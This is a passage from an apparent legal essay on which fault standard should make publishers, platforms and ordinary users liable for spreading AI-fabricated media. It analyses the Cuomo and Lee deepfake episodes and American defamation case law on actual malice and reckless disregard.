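# What people who spread AI-fabricated media should have to know before they are liable

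## Who spreads fabricated media, and what the law can require them to know

Fabricated media are images, video, audio and documents made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. An item that depicts a real person is a deepfake. The person it harms can in principle sue whoever made it, but Chesney and Citron (2019) pointed out in *Deep Fakes* that makers often hide their identity or live beyond the reach of American courts. That leaves amplifiers, the publishers, platforms and ordinary users who pass on items they did not make. Whether an amplifier is liable depends largely on the fault standard, which is the state of mind or degree of carelessness that the injured person must prove. This standard is seldom hard to apply to makers, because they know what they invented. Amplifiers may not know that an item is fabricated, and two American episodes from the summer of 2025 illustrate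 how that happens.

### Cuomo and Lee

On 6 August Chris Cuomo, a host on the cable channel NewsNation, posted a video on X in which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez appeared to denounce a jeans advertisement starring the actress Sydney Sweeney on the floor of the House. He asked why the subject had deserved the time. The speech never took place. The clip came from an Instagram account called MemeRunnerGPT and carried a watermark that read "parody 100% made with AI", according to Salon's *NewsNation's Cuomo falls for AOC Sydney Sweeney deepfake* (2025). After Ocasio-Cortez replied that the clip was fake, Cuomo deleted the post and conceded the point, adding that "it really does sound like you". The Daily Beast's *Chris Cuomo Gives AOC Bizarre Non-Apology After Falling for Sydney Sweeney Deepfake* reports that he said he had not listened to the whole clip, and that he admitted on air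 that night, "I was wrong." He then went back to asking why she had not called on Hamas to surrender. Checking would have taken him a few minutes, because Congress publishes its members' speeches, as the columnist Tufekci (2025) noted in *The AOC deepfake was terrible. The proposed solution is delusional*.

Two weeks earlier, on 22 July, Senator Mike Lee of Utah had posted a letter in which Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, seemed to resign with immediate effect. "Powell's out!" Lee wrote. He soon deleted the post, but a Politico journalist had captured it and published it on her own page, Banking Dive reported. Lee told reporters that seconds after posting, it occurred to him that he had not seen the news anywhere else. "I don't know whether it's legit or not," he said, as quoted in Bowden's *Fed chair Jerome Powell resignation letter fake*. Benny Johnson, a conservative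 influencer who had also shared the letter, told his followers that it was fake, asked them not to share it and apologised, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee deletes post celebrating fake Powell resignation letter*. The same article says Lee had earlier shared a hoax announcement of Jimmy Carter's death and an invented post by Donald Trump.

Exposing the letter did not require special tools. Lead Stories, in *Jerome Powell Did NOT Write a July 22 Federal Reserve Resignation Letter* (2025), compared the letter's garbled seal with the real one, searched the news for a resignation and checked the Federal Reserve's website, which still listed Powell as chair.

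Both men say they did not know they were posting a fake. Lee says he began to doubt the item seconds after he posted it, and Cuomo only when the woman in the video corrected him. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, takes a harsher view of both, as people who do not care whether an item is fake so long as it confirms what they already believe. That is a guess about two men's minds, but if she is right about sharers in general, any rule that requires doubt has a problem, because someone who does not care whether an item is fake may never doubt it.

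### Publishers, platforms and ordinary sharers

Publishers are best placed to check a single item. A newsroom can call the person depicted, look up the transcript and hold the story for an hour. Tufekci observes that large media organisations have staff they can send to disprove a false claim, and that most people do not. Publishers gain audience and revenue by publishing early. They also make an item more credible than it was on an anonymous account, and show it to people who would not otherwise have seen it. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) covers 112 items of AI-made or suspected AI-made content that the British charity Full Fact had checked. One was a video of a Conservative MP announcing his defection to Reform UK. It drew only about 2,000 views online, yet the press discussed the false claim and it came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

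A platform can scan everything its users upload, look for invisible watermarks and see account data that outsiders cannot, but it knows little about any particular post until someone complains. Chesney and Citron accept that a network with millions of postings a day cannot answer complaints immediately. A platform gains from engagement with the whole stream of posts, hardly ever from a single clip, and its reach includes that of nearly everyone else who shares online.

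Ordinary people who share a post can check it only by looking closely and searching online, with perhaps a minute to spare. Most gain nothing but the approval of friends, although Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues think some of the anonymous accounts in their sample probably post partisan fakes for the money that popular posts bring. Chesney and Citron describe how honest people also spread falsehoods through an "information cascade", in which each person assumes that earlier sharers checked the item and makes it a little more credible by passing it on.

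Reach varies widely within this group. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of posts on X around the 2024 US election, found that about 10% of the people who shared images accounted for 80% of the AI-generated ones. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) compared 82,076 posts on X that users had flagged as misleading, of which 6,024 contained AI-generated content. The AI-generated posts came from accounts with fewer followers on average (about 596,000 against 882,000), though a few very large accounts will have raised both figures. After adjustment for the kind of post and account, the AI-generated posts still drew about 16% more reposts and 12% more views. The data omit fakes that no user flagged.

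Lee is hard to place in this grouping. He posted from a personal account that he runs himself, so he resembles an ordinary sharer, but he has a senator's staff and audience. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues give other cases, including Elon Musk, who shared a fabricated image of a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital. The image drew more than 1.7 million views.

### Defamation and the republication rule

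The oldest and most developed American law on spreading falsehoods about people is defamation. It is state law and varies from state to state, as the Digital Media Law Project explains, but many courts start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute. Yale Law Tech (2021) reproduces its four elements. The claimant must prove:

1. a false and defamatory statement about the claimant;
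2. an unprivileged publication of it to someone else;
3. fault amounting at least to negligence on the part of the publisher;
4. either "special harm", which roughly means a provable financial loss, or a statement of a kind that is actionable without it.

In defamation law, "publication" includes showing the item to one other person, so a repost qualifies. A false statement is defamatory only if it tends to lower the community's opinion of the claimant or deter others from dealing with them. The Powell letter was entirely false, but resigning is not disgraceful, and the harm to fear from the letter is a sudden market reaction. The Ocasio-Cortez clip comes closer to being defamatory because it falsely showed her making crude sexual remarks. Its maker could point to the word "parody" on the screen, but Cuomo could hardly do the same, because he presented the speech as real.

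Under the republication rule, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had made it, even if they attribute it to someone else. *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, quotes the maxim "Tale bearers are as bad as the tale makers." Expressing scepticism does not necessarily prevent liability either. In *Martin v. Wilson Publishing*, a 1985 Rhode Island case, a newspaper could be liable for reporting a rumour that a developer had committed arson, even though it said that some residents were stretching the facts. There are exceptions, such as the privilege for fair reports of official proceedings. Under the Restatement, those who merely deliver or transmit someone else's publication are liable only if they know or have reason to know that it is defamatory. Online, much of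 the republication rule is displaced by Section 230, a federal statute that protects both users and providers from being treated as the publisher of other people's content.

Where the rule applies, it treats people who repeat a false statement as if they had made it, but the claimant must still prove they were at fault. The degree of fault required depends on who the claimant is. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of ill will. Chesney and Citron add that the proof must be clear and convincing. Private people can usually win by proving negligence. Ocasio-Cortez and Powell both held public office, so either would have to prove actual malice, but a private business would not. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) makes this point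 about Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor that sued Google after AI-written search results falsely reported that it had settled a lawsuit over deceptive sales practices.

### The fault standards in order

Ranked from the least the claimant must prove to the most, the standards run as follows.

| Fault standard | What the claimant must prove about the amplifier | What it means for someone about to repost a clip |
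|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | No fault at all, only the false and damaging publication | If the clip is false she is liable, however carefully she checked |
| Negligence | She took less care than a reasonable person in her position | She should make the checks a sensible person in her place would make |
| Reckless disregard | She in fact had serious doubts about its truth and posted anyway | If she seriously suspects a fake she must stop; if she suspects nothing she need not look |
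| Actual knowledge | She knew it was false or fabricated | She is safe unless she knows |

Strict liability has mostly disappeared from American defamation law. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that a few states may still apply it when a private person sues over a matter of purely private concern, such as an accusation of adultery. Actual malice covers the bottom two rows of the table.

"Reason to know", the test for people who merely transmit content, falls somewhere between negligence and knowledge. Under the Restatement, a person has reason to know a fact if she has information from which someone of reasonable intelligence would infer it. The test does not require her to look for more. A watermark on the video itself counts as such information, as does a Federal Reserve seal with misspelled words.

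If both posts had defamed a private person, Cuomo and Lee would both lose under strict liability. They would probably lose under negligence too, since the checks were free and quick and both men had good reason to know how public business gets announced. Lee's earlier hoaxes would weaken his defense. The cases would be harder under reckless disregard, because Lee says his doubt came after he posted, Cuomo says he had none, and a court would have to decide whether to believe them. Nothing on the public record proves that either had actual knowledge.

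### Knowing that it is AI, that it is false, or that it will hurt

The table does not specify which facts the knowledge covers. An amplifier may know that a machine made the item, that what it shows did not happen, or that spreading it will injure someone, and can know any one of these without knowing the others.

Labelled satire can be AI-generated without being deceptive. When Andrew Cuomo, Chris's brother, ran for mayor of New York in 2025, one of his advertisements showed him driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. The Columbia Journalism Review judged the scenes immediately recognisable as AI to anyone who spends time online. Everyone who shared the advertisement could know it was synthetic, and hardly anyone was misled. The same clip becomes deceptive if someone removes its label or presents it as real.

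A genuine clip with a false caption deceives viewers without any AI, and this problem is much more common than AI fabrication. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) used software to sort about 150,000 pairs of posts on X and the user-written notes disputing them. Authentic media in a misleading context made up 60% of the image cases and 76% of the video cases, compared with 16% and 13% for AI-generated material. The software agreed with human labels about nine times in ten. A sharer who checks only whether a clip is AI-generated will often get the right answer and still spread a falsehood.

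Some people share altered pictures of real events. In January 2026 a retired American general shared an AI-altered image of the shooting of Alex Pretti, a protester whom US security forces shot in Minneapolis, and the post drew more than 9 million views. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues class a viral AI image of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, being led from a plane as "narrowly inaccurate" because Maduro really was in American custody, so a viewer who believed the image came away with roughly the right idea. They placed 18 of their 112 items in that class. Defamation law similarly does not treat a statement as false because a detail is wrong if its gist is true.

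This matters for drafting because falsity is often easier to establish than AI origin. Full Fact's checkers were unequivocal about AI involvement in only 33 of the 112 cases, and "almost certain" or close to it in 13 more. Yet they could show that all 112 were in some way false or misleading, often because no credible source corroborated the event. Lee, too, had second thoughts because he noticed that nobody else had the story, not because he examined the seal. A statute that punishes passing on an item "knowing it to be AI-generated" would require claimants to prove something that professional fact-checkers frequently cannot. Platforms' own rules mostly avoid this problem. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), platforms typically prohibit AI-made posts for being misleading, hateful or otherwise harmful, as they would any other post.

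The law could also require people to know that the media they spread would cause harm, but this is harder to predict. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found little or no potential for concrete harm in 66 of their 112 items, including some with more than a million views. Existing torts and crimes differ on whether the defendant's state of mind about harm matters. Intentional infliction of emotional distress requires that the defendant meant to cause severe distress or was reckless about causing it. Several states' impersonation offences, which Chesney and Citron survey, require an intent to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. In defamation, fault mainly concerns falsity. A person who believes a fabricated clip is real and posts it to ruin the woman it depicts has therefore not acted with "actual malice", which requires knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it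 is.

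## How American courts define actual malice and reckless disregard

The phrase "actual malice" got its present meaning from a case about a newspaper that had printed someone else's words. On 29 March 1960 the New York Times ran a full-page advertisement in which a committee raising money for Martin Luther King's legal defense described police repression of Black students in the South. The advertisement got several details wrong. Students at Alabama State College had sung the national anthem, not "My Country, 'Tis of Thee", and nobody had padlocked their dining hall. Police had gathered near the campus but had not ringed it, and they had arrested King four times, not seven. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the Montgomery police, sued, although the advertisement never named him. Alabama's courts presumed malice, and a jury awarded him the $500,000 he asked for.

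In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned a libel award. It held that a public official cannot recover for a falsehood about his official conduct unless he proves that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court reasoned that allowing truth as a defense was not enough, because people with accurate criticisms would still keep quiet if they doubted that they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have since urged the Court to reconsider the decision, but it remains the law.

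The Times had spread someone else's false statements, so the Court's treatment of the evidence matters here as much as the rule. Nobody at the paper had checked the advertisement against the paper's own news stories, which would have exposed the mistakes. The Supreme Court held that the presence of those stories in the files did not mean the Times "knew" the advertisement was false. Sullivan had to prove that the people responsible for publishing it had the required state of mind. They had relied on the good reputations of the listed sponsors and on a letter from A. Philip Randolph, the committee's chairman, whom they knew to be responsible. The Court said this was negligence at most. By the same reasoning, a broadcaster whose verification desk has marked a clip as fake does not act with actual malice merely because a producer who never heard about the finding airs the clip.

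Sullivan also pointed out that the Times had refused to retract the advertisement for him but had retracted it for Alabama's governor. The Court did not infer malice from this, partly because the paper had written to ask Sullivan how the text reflected on him and he had sued without answering. It left open whether a refusal to retract could ever be evidence of malice.

### How much time there was to check

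The 1964 rule covered only public officials. In 1967, the U.S. Supreme Court addressed what prominent people outside government must prove when it decided *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts* together with *Associated Press v. Walker*.

Wally Butts was the athletic director of the University of Georgia. The Saturday Evening Post, a magazine owned by Curtis, accused him of fixing a 1962 football game by giving Georgia's plays to Alabama's coach. Its source was George Burnett, an insurance salesman who said a fault on the telephone line let him overhear the two men talking. The editors knew Burnett was on probation over bad cheques, but nobody at the magazine looked at his notes of the call before publication, interviewed the man said to have been with him, or watched film of the game to see whether Alabama had used the information. The writer was not a football expert and did not consult one.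 A jury awarded Butts $60,000 in general damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the total to $460,000.

Edwin Walker, a former army general, had publicly opposed federal intervention to desegregate schools. On 30 September 1962 he was at the University of Mississippi during a riot over the enrolment of James Meredith, a Black student. An Associated Press reporter at the scene wrote that Walker had taken command of the crowd and led a charge against federal marshals. Walker denied this and sued, and a Texas jury awarded him $500,000 in compensation.

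The Supreme Court upheld the award to Butts and overturned Walker's. Justice Harlan, writing for four justices, distinguished the cases by how much time each publisher had. The football story "was in no sense 'hot news'", and its editors recognised that such serious charges needed a thorough investigation. The riot had to be reported at once, and the Associated Press had a competent correspondent there whose account was consistent with what Walker had been saying in public for days. Harlan proposed that public figures who hold no office should recover damages if they prove "highly unreasonable conduct", meaning an extreme departure from the way responsible publishers investigate and report.

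Harlan's standard did not prevail. Chief Justice Warren thought it too uncertain to guide a jury and saw no reason to treat influential private citizens differently from officials. Four other justices agreed with him that the 1964 rule should apply to both, though two of them, Black and Douglas, would have preferred to protect the press from libel judgments altogether. Warren still voted to uphold Butts's award because he found that the magazine had recklessly disregarded the truth. Warren and Harlan both noted that Butts and his daughter had told the magazine before publication that the story was false, and that the staff did not investigate further.

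Lack of time is not a separate defense in a public figure's case, but it is evidence of what the publisher believed. An editor who runs her own correspondent's report ten minutes after it arrives may have had no reason to doubt it. An editor who holds a story for weeks without calling the obvious witness gives jurors more reason to think she did not want to know. A fabricated clip can feel urgent even when its subject is not. The video of Ocasio-Cortez was about a jeans advertisement, and Chris Cuomo would have lost nothing by waiting a day.

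### Serious doubts

The Court later defined "reckless disregard" in a case about a political candidate who had repeated another man's accusation. In June 1962 Phil St. Amant, who was running for office in Louisiana, read out answers from J. D. Albin, a Teamsters member, in a televised speech. One answer falsely implied that Herman Thompson, a deputy sheriff, had taken money from the union local's president. Thompson sued and won $5,000.

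Louisiana's highest court called the broadcast reckless for several reasons. St. Amant had no personal knowledge of Thompson's activities. He relied on Albin's affidavit without evidence that Albin was truthful, and he did not check with anyone at the union office. He gave no thought to whether the words were defamatory, and he wrongly believed he was not responsible for them because he was only quoting.

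In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Justice White wrote for the majority that recklessness does not depend on whether a reasonably prudent person would have published the statement or investigated it first. The claimant needs enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts as to the truth of his publication". Everything the Louisiana court listed was consistent with St. Amant having believed Albin, and there was evidence that he had reason to. He had known Albin for about eight months and said he had verified other parts of Albin's story. Albin had sworn to his answers, repeated them in front of reporters and seemed to be putting himself in danger by speaking.

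The indifferent sharers Pfefferkorn describes are reckless in the ordinary sense of the word, but the *St. Amant* test does not cover them unless they had doubts. Justice White acknowledged the objection that the test rewards publishers who avoid inquiring. He answered that a rule of ordinary care would lead people to censor themselves about public affairs, and that some false statements had to be protected so that true ones would be published.

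A defendant cannot win simply by testifying that he believed what he published. Jurors decide whether to believe him, and White gave examples of stories that make such testimony hard to accept:

- The defendant invented the story.
- The story rests entirely on an unverified anonymous telephone call.
- The allegations are "so inherently improbable that only a reckless man" would circulate them.
- There are obvious reasons to doubt the informant or the accuracy of his reports.

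Each of these is circumstantial evidence that helps to prove the defendant had doubts, despite the defendant's denial. Publishing an implausible story, for instance, is not reckless in itself, but jurors may infer that anyone who read it must have doubted it.

The telephone call is the closest of these examples to a viral clip, since many fakes come from accounts that nobody can identify. But someone who takes an anonymous call has only the caller's word, whereas a viewer of a video seems to see the event for herself and may think it hardly matters who posted it. That makes her claim of good faith more believable, though it becomes less so as people learn how easily anyone can fabricate a video. The Supreme Court has not decided which example applies to viral clips.

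Justice Fortas dissented. He thought St. Amant had a duty to check a serious accusation against someone who was not even his opponent, and that a good-faith check should have protected him even if the accusation proved false.

### Private claimants

In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Court declined to extend the actual malice requirement to everyone whose name appears in the news. The plaintiff, Elmer Gertz, was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man killed by a police officer. American Opinion, the magazine of the anti-communist John Birch Society, falsely claimed that Gertz had a criminal record, called him a "Leninist" and portrayed him as part of a conspiracy against the police. The managing editor had made no effort to verify the charges.

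Justice Powell's majority opinion held that Gertz was a private person, even though he was well known in some circles and the case was in the news. Powell reasoned that people in public life have usually chosen to risk closer scrutiny and can more easily get a reply published. Some people are public figures for all purposes because of their fame or power, and others only for a particular controversy they have entered to influence it. Each state may choose its own standard for private claimants as long as it requires some fault, and most chose negligence.

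Under *Gertz*, a private claimant who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, including damage to reputation and mental anguish. Presumed damages, which a jury awards without proof of loss, and punitive damages both require actual malice. In 1985 the Court dropped that requirement for speech on purely private matters. Some states give the press more protection. Florida, for example, requires anyone suing a media organisation to prove actual injury, according to *Loomer v. Maher* (M.D. Fla. 2026).

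Gertz went back to trial, and in 1981 a second jury awarded him $100,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages. The federal appeals court upheld the verdict, including the finding of actual malice. The evidence went well beyond the editor's failure to check the story. He had settled on the story line in advance, given it to a writer known for calling people communists without good reason, and then added defamatory material of his own.

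### Not looking, and refusing to look

In both *Sullivan* and *St. Amant*, the Court held that failure to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice. A person who believes a story has no particular reason to check it, so failing to check is as consistent with belief as with doubt.

Some failures to check are harder to explain innocently. In 1983, Daniel Connaughton ran for municipal judge in Hamilton, Ohio. The local paper, the Journal News, supported the incumbent, whose director of court services had resigned and faced bribery charges. A week before the election, the paper ran a front-page story in which Alice Thompson, a grand jury witness, accused Connaughton of "dirty tricks". She said he had offered her and her sister jobs and a trip to Florida in return for their help with the bribery investigation. Connaughton and the others in a position to know denied it.

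The paper had two easy ways to test Thompson's account. The sister, the most important witness to the bribery, could have confirmed or contradicted it, but no reporter interviewed her. Connaughton had also given the paper recordings of his interview with the two women, but nobody there listened to them before the story ran. The editorial director testified that he had not expected to learn anything new from them. An editor today could also say he thought the recordings were AI fakes, an excuse that hardly anyone would have believed in 1983.

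The jury awarded $5,000 in compensation and $195,000 in punitive damages, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Harte-Hanks Communications, Inc. v. Connaughton* (1989). The Court first held that a public figure cannot prove actual malice just by showing an extreme departure from professional standards, so Harlan's 1967 test does not apply. Showing that a newspaper wanted to help a candidate or sell more copies is not enough either. The justices then reasoned that, given its verdict, the jury must have disbelieved the editorial director's explanation for ignoring the tapes, the paper's explanation for not contacting the sister, and the staff's claim to have believed Thompson. Without those explanations, the most likely reason for not listening to the tapes was that the staff feared what they would hear.

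The Court called this the "purposeful avoidance of the truth" and distinguished it from a mere failure to investigate. LSD.Law's *Harte-Hanks Communications, Inc. v. Connaughton*, a study guide for law students, describes the typical case as a publisher who deliberately fails to consult obvious sources that would confirm or refute a questionable story. On this description, the defendant must already have reason to question the story, and the source must be obvious. Someone who posts a fabricated clip without running it through detection software has merely failed to investigate, but someone who is offered the original recording and refuses to open it has done something closer to what the Journal News did.

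### Clear and convincing proof

Claimants in most civil cases must show that their version of the facts is more likely true than not. A public figure must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard but one that falls short of the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a customs case, the U.S. Court of International Trade described clear and convincing evidence as leaving the judge or jury with "an abiding conviction" that the facts alleged are highly probable. If jurors thought there was a 60% chance that a producer seriously doubted a clip before airing it, she would lose under the ordinary civil standard and win under this one, although courts do not assign exact percentages to either standard.

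A judge who thinks that no reasonable jury could find clear and convincing evidence of actual malice must end the case before trial, a step called summary judgment. If a claimant wins at trial, appeal judges must decide independently whether the record establishes actual malice, instead of simply deferring to the jury as they usually would. The Supreme Court did this in *Harte-Hanks*, though it accepted the jury's view of which witnesses were lying.

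A defamation suit over a false report can fail for lack of evidence of actual malice, as a recent case shows. On 13 May 2023 the Washington Post reported that Trump Media, the president's social media company, had paid a $240,000 finder's fee for help arranging $8 million in loans. Trump Media sued for $3.8 billion. Evidence exchanged before trial showed that the company had not paid the fee, and the newspaper published a correction on 22 May 2026. Six weeks later Judge Thomas Barber granted the Post summary judgment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge rules for the Washington Post in $3.8B defamation suit* (2026) quotes his finding that Trump Media had "failed to present evidence that would allow a jury to find" actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. The company claimed the correction as a win and said it would consider an appeal.

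Barber's initial order was brief and promised a full opinion. The best account of the reporting is the Post's own motion, which presents the newspaper's work favorably and is reproduced in *Trump Media Group Loses Lawsuit Against Washington Post* (Volokh, 2026). According to the motion, the reporter, Drew Harwell, interviewed a company co-founder who had become a whistleblower and was willing to be named. The co-founder's lawyers repeatedly told Harwell that Trump Media had paid the fee. Harwell saw an invoice for it and an unsigned fee agreement, asked the lawyers to review a summary of the facts, and contacted the company eight days before publication.

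Neither document proved payment, since companies do not always pay their invoices. A jury in a negligence case might have asked why Harwell did not insist on a bank record, but under the actual malice standard the invoice and the agreement helped the Post because they gave him reasons to believe what the lawyers told him. The newspaper's lawyers correctly noted that the law does not require such a thorough investigation, though Harwell's made the case much easier to defend. Few people who repost a clip could produce comparable evidence.

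### Repeating a claim after doubts arise

Courts judge a defendant's state of mind at the time of publication. If Lee's doubts about the Powell letter really arose after the post, they do not establish actual malice.

*Loomer v. Maher* is a recent application of this rule. In September 2024, the comedian Bill Maher suggested on his HBO show that the activist Laura Loomer might be having an affair with Donald Trump. Her lawsuit failed mainly because the judge thought reasonable viewers would have understood the remark as a joke. He added that she would have lost even if it had been a statement of fact, because there was no evidence of actual malice. Maher and HBO had not asked her for comment, refused to retract the remark and mocked her again a week later, but the court held that none of this proved what Maher believed when he made the remark.

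When a defendant republishes an item, a court considers what he knew at that point, including anything he had learned since he first published it. Most American courts treat a web page as published once, however long it stays up, but a defendant usually republishes an item if he changes its substance or takes a further step to bring it to a new audience.

In November 2014 Rolling Stone published "A Rape on Campus", an article by Sabrina Rubin Erdely about a student it called Jackie, who said several men had raped her at a University of Virginia fraternity house. The article portrayed Nicole Eramo, the associate dean who dealt with sexual assault cases, as having discouraged Jackie from reporting the crime. Other journalists soon found serious problems with Jackie's account. On 5 December the magazine put an editor's note above the online article, in which it acknowledged discrepancies and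 said its trust in Jackie had been misplaced. The article stayed online beneath the note until the magazine retracted it in April 2015.

The judge in *Eramo v. Rolling Stone* ruled that Eramo was a public figure for this controversy, so she had to prove actual malice. He left it to the jury to decide whether the December version was a new publication. In November 2016 the jurors decided that it was, and that the magazine and its parent company, Wenner Media, had published it with actual malice. The editors had put their doubts in writing by the time that version appeared. The jury also found that Erdely had acted with actual malice in the article and in interviews about it. It awarded $3 million, $2 million of it against Erdely. The parties settled in April 2017 on confidential terms, so no appeals court ruled on whether adding the note had republished the article.

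The verdict gives publishers a reason not to add warnings to stories they doubt. A warning gives readers better information, but it is also written proof of doubt and may restart the limitations period. A publisher who says nothing avoids both risks. The prudent response to serious doubts is to take the disputed passages down. The magazine's note might have been less damaging if it had been published on its own.

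A lawsuit by Devin Nunes, then a Republican congressman, involved a much smaller act of republication. In 2018 the journalist Ryan Lizza wrote an Esquire article about an Iowa dairy farm owned by Nunes's family. Nunes said it falsely implied that he had conspired to hide the farm's use of undocumented workers, and he sued in September 2019. About seven weeks later Lizza tweeted a link to the article and recommended it.

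In *Nunes v. Lizza* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held that Nunes had not adequately alleged actual malice in the original article, but had adequately alleged it in Lizza's later tweet linking to the article. The judges thought that the tweet reached out to a new audience and that, because Lizza knew about Nunes's denial by then, he had plausibly purposefully avoided the truth. At that early stage, judges must assume that the facts the claimant alleges are true. In 2023, after the two sides had gathered evidence, the trial judge granted summary judgment to Lizza and Esquire's owner, Hearst, because the article's claim about undocumented labour was substantially true, so no jury decided what Lizza believed when he posted the link.

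The Eighth Circuit's ruling is hard to defend if it means a denial is enough. Anyone could then create evidence of actual malice by suing over a story and waiting for its author to mention it again. In *Harte-Hanks*, the Supreme Court observed that public figures deny accusations so routinely that a denial alone hardly alerts a conscientious reporter to a mistake. The ruling in Rolling Stone's case is easier to defend because the editors themselves had doubts.

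### An anonymous clip of a senator

Suppose a producer at a local television station finds a 20-second video on X in which a senator appears to promise a donor her vote on a bill in return for $50,000. The video is fabricated. An anonymous account posted it, and it has two million views. The producer puts it on the six o'clock news, where the presenter says that the senator "was caught on camera". Section 230 covers online services and their users, so it does not protect the broadcast. The accusation is false and defamatory, and it concerns the senator's official conduct, so she must prove that the producer acted with actual malice.

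**(a) The clip has a visible AI label.** If the words "AI-generated" appear in the corner of the picture throughout, the senator has a strong case. The label is an obvious reason to doubt the clip, and jurors would find it hard to believe that a professional watched the whole video without noticing it. If somebody at the station cropped the label out, that is close to proof of actual knowledge, provided that the same person chose to air the clip or told the producer. The case is weaker if the label is easy to miss. The producer might say that she saw a copy from which someone else had removed it, or that, like Chris Cuomo, she had not played the whole clip. The senator would have to persuade the jury that the excuse was untrue, because careless viewing is only negligence.

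**(b) The clip has no label and seems to come from a plausible source.** Suppose the anonymous account has previously posted genuine footage of the senator's fundraisers, and the senator's public schedule shows that she was at the hotel in the video on the evening shown. The producer checks both facts but does not call the senator's office. This is careless, since one call would have produced a denial and perhaps a witness, and a jury applying negligence could well find against the producer. Under *St. Amant* the producer probably wins, because she had some reason to trust the source and failing to call does not show that she doubted it. If she had held the story for a week, the senator could argue, as Butts did, that the station had plenty of time to check. That would help the senator only if the delay suggested that the producer was avoiding an answer.

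The result is less certain if the account has no history and the producer checked nothing. The station's story then rests entirely on an unverified anonymous clip, which brings it close to White's example of the anonymous telephone call. The senator would argue that nobody in a newsroom in 2026 assumes such a clip is real. The producer would answer that it looked real and she believed it. A person can know that fakes are common without doubting a particular clip, so a judge could reasonably dismiss the case before trial if nothing else suggested that she had doubts. An email telling a colleague that the video "looks off" would probably be enough to send the case to a jury.

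**(c) The senator's office has denied it.** At seven o'clock, after the station has aired the clip as in (b), a spokesman emails the producer to say that it is fake. The email does not show what she knew or believed at six. Most courts would not treat leaving the segment on the station's website as a new publication. If she airs the clip again at eleven or posts it with a new caption, most courts would treat that as a new publication, and the jury could consider everything she had learned by then.

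An email that says only "this is fake" should still not be enough, because a senator who had sold her vote would probably send the same one. The case is different if the spokesman attaches the hotel's own recording of the event and names the donor, who says the conversation never took place. If the producer watches the recording and sees that the clip does not match it, she knows the clip is false. If she airs the clip again without opening the attachment, she is in much the same position as the Journal News, which did not listen to its tapes, and her testimony that she still thought the video was real would be hard to believe.

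## The case for keeping actual malice as the standard

A producer who airs a fabricated clip, honestly believing it is real, will usually defeat a senator's lawsuit, even if one phone call would have exposed the fake. Defenders of actual malice accept that result, and some would extend it to every claimant, including a poll worker. They think nobody should pay damages for spreading a false item about public matters unless they knew it was false or seriously doubted it.

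Justice William Brennan, who wrote the 1964 opinion in the New York Times case, proposed the wider rule in *Rosenbloom v. Metromedia* (1971). A Philadelphia radio station had reported the arrest of George Rosenbloom, a distributor of nudist magazines. After a criminal jury acquitted him, he sued the station for libel. Brennan argued that a subject of public interest does not become less so because a private person is involved, so Rosenbloom had to prove actual malice, as a public official would. Only two other justices joined Brennan's opinion. Three years later, five justices rejected the rule in Elmer Gertz's case, including Harry Blackmun, who had joined Brennan in *Rosenbloom*.

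States may still adopt Brennan's rule, and a few have. Since 2020, New York has required proof of actual malice in nearly every suit over a public statement on an issue of public interest. Courts in Colorado and Indiana apply the same test to private claimants when the subject is of public concern. The press has mostly focused on preserving the 1964 decision itself. The Media Law Resource Center, an association of media companies and their lawyers, published a long defense of it in 2022, after Justices Thomas and Gorsuch had questioned it.

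### Why mistakes should go unpunished

The case for actual malice starts from Justice Brennan's 1964 observation that "erroneous statement is inevitable in free debate". Reporters have to publish before they are certain, so even careful ones are sometimes wrong. In a negligence suit, jurors decide whether a publisher's checks were reasonable when they already know that the clip was fake, and by then it is easy to name a check that would have caught it. A cautious publisher will therefore drop some items that she believes are true but could not defend in court.

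A hypothetical example shows how caution about liability can keep genuine footage off the air. On the night of a riot, a newsroom receives 100 clips from strangers, of which 90 are genuine and 10 are fabricated. Quick checks confirm 60 of the genuine clips and expose 4 of the fakes. The other 36 clips, 30 of them genuine, can't be verified before the broadcast. If the station's lawyer insists on dropping all 36, viewers avoid seeing 6 fakes but miss 30 genuine clips of the riot. Under the actual malice standard, the editor may air the clips she believes are genuine.

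The result depends on how many of the doubtful clips are fake. If 30 of the 36 were, dropping them all would be sensible, and the share of fakes rises as fabrication gets cheaper. Defenders of actual malice can reply that an editor who knew most such clips were fake would probably have serious doubts about each one, so their standard would also deter her from publishing them. A later section examines how often publishers hold back true stories for fear of liability.

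A negligence standard also makes lawsuits longer. A jury usually decides whether a newsroom took reasonable care, after hearing journalism experts from each side. Actual malice lets a judge end a weak case before trial, as Judge Barber did when Trump Media sued the Washington Post. The cost of a trial could close a small publisher even if it wins.

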